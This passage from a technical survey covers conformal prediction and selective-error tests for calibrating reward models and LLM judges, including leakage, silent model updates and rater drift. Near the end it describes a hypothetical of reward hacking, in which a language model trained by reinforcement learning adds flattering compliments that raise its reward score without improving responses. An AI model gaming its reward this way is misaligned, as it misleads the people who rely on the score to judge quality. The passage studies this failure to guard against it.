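Voting increased the acceptance rate and reduced the selective error rate on all three datasets. Even with voting, one in five accepted answers on MSC was wrong, although the risk was within its limit.

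Judges built on different models need different cut-offs because their scores are on different scales. The paper's method, MC³, first finds a cut-off for each judge and then multiplies all the cut-offs by one common factor, chosen so that the majority vote meets the limit. It accepted more pairs than the other valid ways of combining different models. Calibrating each judge separately before voting raised the risk to as much as 15.4%. MC³ uses the same calibration labels for both steps, which is a smaller flaw. A borrower with several reward models could set the ratios between cut-offs on the fitting labels, then run the binomial test on the majority's decisions to limit the selective error rate.

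*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses choosing the best of 5 to 20 responses. The method first uses conformal prediction to find a shortlist length $k$ such that the judge's top $k$ responses include the human choice at least 90% of the time. It then picks the top response if its score exceeds the next score on the shortlist by a large enough gap, and abstains otherwise. The binomial test sets the required gap, using only calibration items whose shortlist contains the human choice.

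With a 10% limit at each step, the combined target is $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ agreement. This also requires assuming that the shortlist doesn't miss the human choice more often when the gap is large. With ten candidates, the strongest judge accepted 64% to 72% of items across four datasets and met the target in 95% to 97% of splits. The binomial test without a shortlist accepted 50% to 58% of items and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

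Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to confidence that ranks errors less well when there are many candidates. Poor ranking can explain a low acceptance rate but not the missed targets, because the binomial test stays valid without good ranking. Some of the figures for the direct test also conflict. For one judge on TL;DR, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet it reportedly reached 81% in 53.8% of splits. With that average and standard deviation, it could reach 81% in less than a third of splits. Because the direct test needs no extra assumption, a borrower choosing among eight drafts could start by applying it to the gap between the two highest scores.

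### Using the margin as the confidence

These preference tests all used language models as judges, not released reward models. The binomial test should still work with a reward model, because it uses confidence only to decide which pairs to accept. The confidence score can be any number the team can calculate without the calibration labels, such as the size of the margin. Ranking pairs by margin also gives the same order as ranking them by the model's stated probability, at any temperature.

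If the margin ranks errors poorly, the guarantee still holds but the system accepts fewer pairs. If a model is wrong on 28% of pairs whatever the margin, the test will usually accept nothing at a 10% limit. *SCOPE* reports a milder case on MT-Bench. Two judges had similar accuracy (74% and 77%), but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.69 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The system accepted 25% of pairs with the first judge and 50% with the second. This measure is only a rough guide to the share accepted, though, as a third judge with 77% accuracy and a value of 0.74 had 54% of pairs accepted.

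The multi-expert paper comes closest to testing a reward margin, because it also scored each response separately and used the difference between the two scores. When the score was the response's log probability, the system accepted 79% of pairs on ESConv but only 39% on MSC, where the difference was much worse at predicting which response people preferred.

Evidence on real reward margins is mixed. WildReward was more accurate on pairs with larger margins, but in *Diverging Preferences* the size of the margin hardly distinguished contested pairs from clear ones. A few errors among the largest margins, for example on truncated responses, can also make the test fail at its strictest cut-off and stop before it tries looser ones that might have passed.

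A team can check for both problems by sorting its fitting pairs by margin size and counting the errors among those with the largest margins. If raters rejected 10 of the model's 40 most confident picks, the model almost certainly can't meet a 10% limit at that cut-off, and the team should look for a better score before using its calibration labels.

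## What coverage survives when the training data is unknown

A borrower can set a valid conformal threshold without knowing the reward model's training data. Once the model is fixed, its prediction sets contain the rater's choice at or above the target rate, as long as the calibration pairs and future pairs are exchangeable. The training data still affects how often the system abstains. Coverage can fall below the target if calibration pairs were in the training data, or if something changes after calibration.

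### Why the training data drops out of the proof

Define a pair's surprise as the rejected response's score minus the chosen response's score. The proof uses the rank of the new pair's surprise among the calibration surprises. It treats the reward model only as a fixed rule that turns a pair and a rater's choice into a number. Applying the same rule to exchangeable pairs gives exchangeable numbers, even if the rule was generated at random rather than learned from 26 million comparisons.

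If a random number generator produced the scores, raters would prefer the higher-scored response half the time at every margin. A 90% threshold would leave a single answer on the 20% of pairs with the largest margins. Half of those answers would be wrong, which is 10% of all pairs, so coverage would still be 90%. In the invented reliability diagram, the same target left a single answer on 47% of pairs, and raters rejected 21% of those answers, so the better model gave more single answers and more accurate ones at the same coverage.

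*C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds in training language models, has the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee holds for any fixed language model, and training only lowers the threshold. But each further training step produces a different model, so the old threshold no longer applies.

### The exact condition

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state precisely what the guarantee requires. Let $X_i$ be a prompt with its two responses, $Y_i$ the rater's choice, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ all the data that shaped the scoring rule. It is enough that the calibration pairs and the future pair are exchangeable and that, taken together, they are independent of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$:

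$$\big((X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_{n+1},Y_{n+1})\big)\perp\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ does not have to resemble the borrower's pairs. It includes the developer's training set, the labels the borrower used to refit the head, and any labels that helped the borrower choose between reward models.

A weaker condition is also enough. The calibration pairs and the future pair only have to be exchangeable *given* $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$:

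$$\big((X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_{n+1},Y_{n+1})\big)\;\big|\;\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}\quad\text{is exchangeable.}$$

Suppose a developer trained the reward model on part of a public log of conversations, and a borrower draws both calibration pairs and future pairs at random from the whole log. Some of these pairs are in the training data, so they are not independent of it. Coverage still holds, because a calibration pair is as likely as a future pair to be in the training data.

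The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for claims about hidden rewards also requires the labels to be independent of one another, given the pairs. If one rater labels ten pairs, that rater's habits can break this assumption.

### What fresh labels add

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, consider a user who receives a classifier and its accuracy but has no labels. They set the threshold as if the classifier's own predictions were the true labels. The coverage guarantee then drops from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the classifier's error rate.

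One lemma in their proof doesn't hold in general, but a simpler argument gives the same result. The classifier's prediction falls outside its own set with probability at most $\alpha$ and differs from the true label with probability $\beta$, so the probability that either happens is at most $\alpha+\beta$. When neither happens, the set contains the true label, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\beta$.

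For a reward model that agrees with raters on 72% of pairs, a 90% target would guarantee only 62% coverage. Always keeping the higher-scored response would do better, with 72%. The borrower would also need labels to find out whether the 72% applies to its own pairs and raters. In Flechsig and Pilz's example, which sorts people into four classes by height and weight, a 95% target gave 95.1% coverage with labels and 86.8% without.

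### When calibration pairs have leaked

Leakage breaks the condition when calibration pairs are more likely than future pairs to be in the training data. A model trained on a pair's label will usually give the chosen response a larger margin, so leaked pairs tend to have unusually low surprises. These lower the threshold, so the system gives single answers on pairs where it should abstain.

The size of the damage has a simple limit. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ calibration pairs leaked, and the other $n-m$ are exchangeable with the future pair. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest surprise. At most $m$ of the $k$ smallest surprises belong to leaked pairs, so at least $k-m$ belong to clean ones, and the threshold is no lower than the $(k-m)$-th smallest clean surprise. A new surprise is equally likely to hold each of the $n-m+1$ ranks among the clean ones, so

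$$\text{coverage}\ge\frac{k-m}{n-m+1}.$$

The worst case occurs when every leaked pair falls at or below the threshold. To restore the target for an assumed number of leaked pairs, the team can use a later position in the sorted list:

$$k=m+\big\lceil(1-\alpha)(n-m+1)\big\rceil.$$

For 200 calibration pairs and a 90% target, this gives:

| Leaked pairs | Worst-case coverage with the 181st value | Position that restores 90% |
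|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 181st |
| 10 | 0.895 | 182nd |
| 40 | 0.876 | 185th |
| 100 | 0.80 | 191st |

The loss of coverage is modest because most leaked pairs would have fallen below the threshold anyway. Without the leakage, only about four of 40 leaked pairs would have had a surprise above it, so about four large values are missing when the threshold is set.

If there was no leakage, guarding against heavy leakage sets the threshold higher than necessary. The 191st value is also the threshold for a 95% target on clean data. In the invented diagram, moving to it would cut the share of pairs with a single answer from 47% to 28%. A team that wants 90% confidence in this particular threshold, rather than only the right coverage on average, needs a still later value. With 100 clean pairs, that is the 95th clean value, so with 100 leaked pairs added, it is the 195th of 200.

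The binomial test for the selective error rate needs a similar correction, because leaked pairs inflate the number of correct answers. The team can subtract $m$ from the number of accepted pairs and leave the number of errors unchanged. For example, five errors in 100 accepted pairs pass the test at a 10% limit, but if 20 of those pairs may have leaked, the team has to test five errors in 80 pairs, which fails.

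### Other bounds for contaminated calibration data

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, reach almost the same bound for a different task. Their method marks the parts of an artificially sharpened image that a user can trust, and the image model may have trained on some of the calibration images. With $n_{\text{new}}$ clean calibration images, they prove that

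$$\text{error}\le\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n_{\text{new}}+1}.$$

With 40 leaked items out of 200, this allows an error of 12.5%, while the rank argument gives 12.4%. The difference comes from rounding $k$ up to a whole number. Adame and colleagues also handle errors that vary in size, whereas a prediction set for a preference pair either contains the rater's choice or doesn't.

Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, assume instead that each calibration item independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from a contaminating distribution. Let $F_1(q)$ be the share of clean items with a surprise of at most $q$, and $F_2(q)$ the same share for contaminated items. For a clean future item, they prove that

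$$\text{coverage}\ge 1-\alpha-\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_2(q)-F_1(q)\big]\ge 1-\alpha-\varepsilon\,d_{\text{KS}},$$

where $q$ is the threshold and $d_{\text{KS}}$, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest difference between $F_1$ and $F_2$ at any value.

If a fifth of the calibration pairs leaked and nothing is known about $d_{\text{KS}}$, it could be as large as 1, and the second inequality guarantees only 70% coverage. The first is much better. $F_2(q)$ can't exceed 1, and the average of $F_1(q)$ is the coverage itself. Substituting both and rearranging gives a miss rate of at most

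$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\varepsilon},$$

or 12.5% again. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove this limit directly. For mild leakage, Clarkson and colleagues' first inequality is more informative than any worst case. If leaked pairs fall below the threshold 7 percentage points more often than clean pairs do, a fifth of leaked pairs costs only 1.4 points of coverage.

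Contamination can also raise coverage. Clarkson and colleagues show that coverage of clean items stays at or above the target when the contaminated surprises tend to be larger than the clean ones. For classifiers, random label errors usually have this effect. When they added random label errors at a rate of 20%, sets with a 90% target contained the clean label 95% to 99% of the time. Careless raters should affect a preference threshold in the same way. It would cover careful choices more often than the target, and the system would abstain more often than necessary.

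### When future pairs have leaked too

Leakage does not harm overall coverage if it affects calibration pairs and future pairs equally. Clarkson and colleagues note that the ordinary guarantee still holds for future items from the same contaminated mixture. For instance, a team might calibrate on prompts from public forums and then serve users who paste in prompts from those forums.

Average coverage can hide a difference between pairs that leaked into the reward model's training data and pairs that didn't. If a fifth of both the calibration pairs and the future pairs leaked, coverage might be 100% on the leaked pairs and 87.5% on the rest, which averages to 90%. Users who bring original prompts would then get less coverage than the 90% target.

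### Looking for leakage

If the training data is public, the team can search it for overlap with the evaluation data. Lambert describes checks that look for eight-word sequences shared between training and evaluation prompts. Overlap is common even in well-known datasets. Lin and colleagues set aside 24,806 pairs for a final test, then removed 2,245 of them (9%) because they shared a prompt with data already used. Only 121 of those shared a prompt with the training split. The others matched prompts in the validation and test splits, which can still influence the choice of model.

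A borrower who can't see the training data can compare how often the reward model agrees with raters on fresh pairs and on published ones. The same raters should label both groups without knowing which is which, so that differences between raters don't affect the comparison. With 150 pairs in each group and agreement near 72%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so only a gap of 10 points or more can be distinguished from sampling noise.

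Published pairs can be easier for reasons other than leakage, so a large gap doesn't prove leakage. The dataset paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided the correct answer for some of the original RewardBench's hard chat prompts. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, even if they never saw those prompts. Leakage is also possible when a benchmark is recent, because most benchmarks before RewardBench 2 reused prompts from widely used tests, according to Malik and colleagues.

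Rewording gives a more specific test. Lambert describes versions of benchmarks such as MATH with slightly altered questions, which help reveal models that learned the originals. For preference pairs, the team can lightly paraphrase both responses and check how far the margin in favour of the published choice falls. This needs no new labels, so the team can run it on a thousand published pairs. It should also paraphrase some fresh pairs, because small changes to the text can shrink margins even without leakage. A much larger drop on the published pairs points to memorisation. A small drop is weaker evidence against it, since a developer may have trained on paraphrases too.

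Calibrating on fresh pairs is safer because it makes $m$ zero and the training data irrelevant. The team should also keep those labels private, because if it publishes them, the provider may train its next model on them.

### How much coverage a later change can cost

Fresh calibration pairs don't protect against later changes. Barber and colleagues limit the loss using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $d_i$ be this distance between the distribution of the $i$-th calibration surprise and that of the new surprise. If the pairs are independent, then

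$$\text{lost coverage}\le\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(2d_i-d_i^2\big).$$

Suppose a team replaced its language model after collecting 150 of its 200 calibration pairs, and the change moved the surprises by a distance of 0.05. The 50 newer pairs add nothing to the sum, so the bound is $150\times0.0975/201$, or 7.3 percentage points. If all 200 pairs predate the change, the formula gives 9.7 points, but a simpler argument gives 5. The threshold doesn't depend on the new pair, so the chance that the new surprise falls below it can change by at most the distance, 0.05.

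The bound depends on the surprises rather than the text, so a new language model that writes in a different style does not reduce coverage if the margins and the raters' agreement with them stay the same. However, the distance between the old and new surprises is rarely known in advance. The direction of the change is rarely known either, so coverage may rise instead of falling.

Coverage losses on real data range from small to severe. Barber and colleagues found 85.2% coverage for a 90% target on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On patients from the original source, four models met a 90% target and the fifth reached 80.3%. On a second source, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%. The study attributes the fifth model's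 shortfall on the original source to miscalibrated probabilities, but those can't break the coverage guarantee, so small samples are a likelier cause.

Preference sets can't fail that badly if the system often abstains by returning both answers, because those sets always include the correct one. If it gives a single answer on 47% of pairs, coverage can't drop below 53%. The kidney models gave a single answer for almost every patient in the original data, which suggests they had little such protection.

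### Silent updates by the provider

A company that offers a reward model as a service may replace it without telling its users. The calibration pairs and future pairs may still be exchangeable, but their surprises then come from different scoring rules.

Updating the reward model can change coverage even if the new model ranks every pair as before. Suppose the update doubles all scores. In the diagram, which uses invented data, a threshold of 1.61 on the new margins is equivalent to 0.805 on the old ones, so the share of pairs with a single answer rises from 47% to 70% and coverage falls from 90% to 82%. If the update halved the scores instead, coverage would rise to 98%, but only 13% of pairs would get a single answer.

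The team can detect an update by rescoring the same fifty pairs every day and comparing the results with their original scores. An unchanged model should give the same scores apart from small numerical noise, so this check needs no labels and almost no statistics. After an update, the team can score the saved calibration pairs with the new model and calculate a new threshold. The old labels remain valid as long as the new model wasn't trained on them and the raters and the kind of pairs haven't changed.

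### New responses and new raters

Unlabelled pairs can reveal a new mix of prompts or a new language model. The team can take a few thousand recent pairs and a few thousand from the calibration period, and compare the sizes of their margins. If the share of large margins has changed, coverage has probably changed too. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to estimate the loss of coverage and reduce that loss.

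Unlabelled data can't show whether new raters have different tastes, because the prompts, responses and margins stay the same. Checking this takes new labels, which are most useful on pairs with a single answer, since only a single answer can miss the rater's choice. If raters used to reject 21% of single answers and now reject 20 out of 60, that many rejections would occur only about 2% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. When 47% of pairs have a single answer, these 60 labels give as much information about misses as roughly 130 labels on random pairs.

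If the team knows when a change happened, it can recalibrate using only later pairs. Fifty of them are enough for a 90% threshold, though coverage then has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the change was gradual or its date is unknown, Barber and colleagues recommend giving older pairs less weight. One option is to multiply the weight by a factor $\rho$ below 1 for each step into the past. If a sudden change occurred $j$ pairs ago, the lost coverage is at most $\rho^{\,j}$. With $\rho=0.95$ and 50 pairs since the change, this limit is 8 points, but the effective sample size is only about 39. On the electricity data, weights that decayed more slowly raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

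### Why the training data wouldn't supply the right weights

If the team knows exactly what changed, weights like those for deliberately chosen calibration pairs can restore the full guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues make each pair's weight proportional to

$$w(x,y)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(x,y),$$

which is how much more common such a pair is in future use ($Q$) than in the calibration data ($P$). The distribution of the reward model's training data doesn't appear in this ratio.

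Suppose coding prompts make up 40% of the calibration pairs but will make up 70% of future pairs, and nothing else changes. Each coding pair gets a weight of $0.7/0.4=1.75$, and each of the others gets $0.3/0.6=0.5$. The team can count both shares in its own logs. Learning that code made up 5% of the reward model's training data might explain why the model does badly on code, and would help in a search for leaked pairs, but it wouldn't change either weight or help correct the threshold.

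The ratio isn't always available. A new language model may write responses that the old one would never have produced, and no weighting of the calibration pairs can account for these. If the raters change, the ratio depends on how the new raters choose, so estimating it takes new labels, which the team could use to set a new threshold directly. Errors in an estimated ratio can also reduce coverage even when nothing has changed. Weights fixed in advance, such as those that decline with age, don't have this problem.

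### What no method can guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every individual input, under every possible distribution, must be nearly useless. When inputs almost never repeat, the method must include each possible answer in its prediction set at least 90% of the time, even where the data are easy to predict. For preference pairs, it can leave out A at most 10% of the time and B at most 10% of the time, so it can give a single answer on at most 20% of pairs, no more than with random scores.

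The proof adds to the population an extremely rare pair on which raters always choose B. A calibration set will almost never contain this pair, so the method can't detect whether it has been added. To be safe, the method has to include B for that pair, and the same argument applies to every other pair.

**Responses optimised against the score.** Reinforcement learning pushes responses toward higher scores, even where the score is wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how optimised systems concentrate on actions that look good only because of estimation errors, and calls the resulting shift in the data self-inflicted.

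Suppose training causes a language model to open half of its responses with a compliment that adds 3 points to the reward model's score but doesn't affect which response raters prefer. In half of all pairs, exactly one response has the compliment. If the two are otherwise equally good and the extra points nearly always push the margin past the threshold, the system keeps only the response with the compliment, but raters prefer the other one half the time. With the usual 90% coverage on the remaining pairs, overall coverage is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9=70\%$.

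Fresh labels restore the coverage guarantee only until the next round of training. *Conformal Policy Control* instead uses data from an older, safe policy to decide how far the optimised policy may depart from it. This can help a team that controls the training, but not a borrower who scores text from outsiders, because the outsiders can keep adjusting their responses until the score is high.

The coverage figures in the next table are for a 90% target.

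| Unknown | Effect on coverage | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward model trained on | None without leakage, but it affects how often the system abstains | Share of unlabelled pairs with a single answer |
| Whether calibration pairs leaked | At least 87.6% if 40 of 200 leaked | Fresh and published pairs with the same raters, then paraphrases |
| Whether future pairs leaked equally | None on average, but lower on new material | Separate coverage for new and published prompts |
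| Whether the provider changed the model | Can rise or fall | Daily scores for fifty saved pairs |
| Whether prompts or responses changed | Can rise or fall | Margin sizes on recent unlabelled pairs |
| Whether raters changed | Can rise or fall, but not below the share of pairs with two answers | New labels on single answers |
| Which prompts are hard for the model | None on average, but lower on hard prompts | Labels within categories chosen in advance |
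| Whether someone optimised responses against the score | Can fall far below the target | Fresh labels on current responses, repeated after each round of training |
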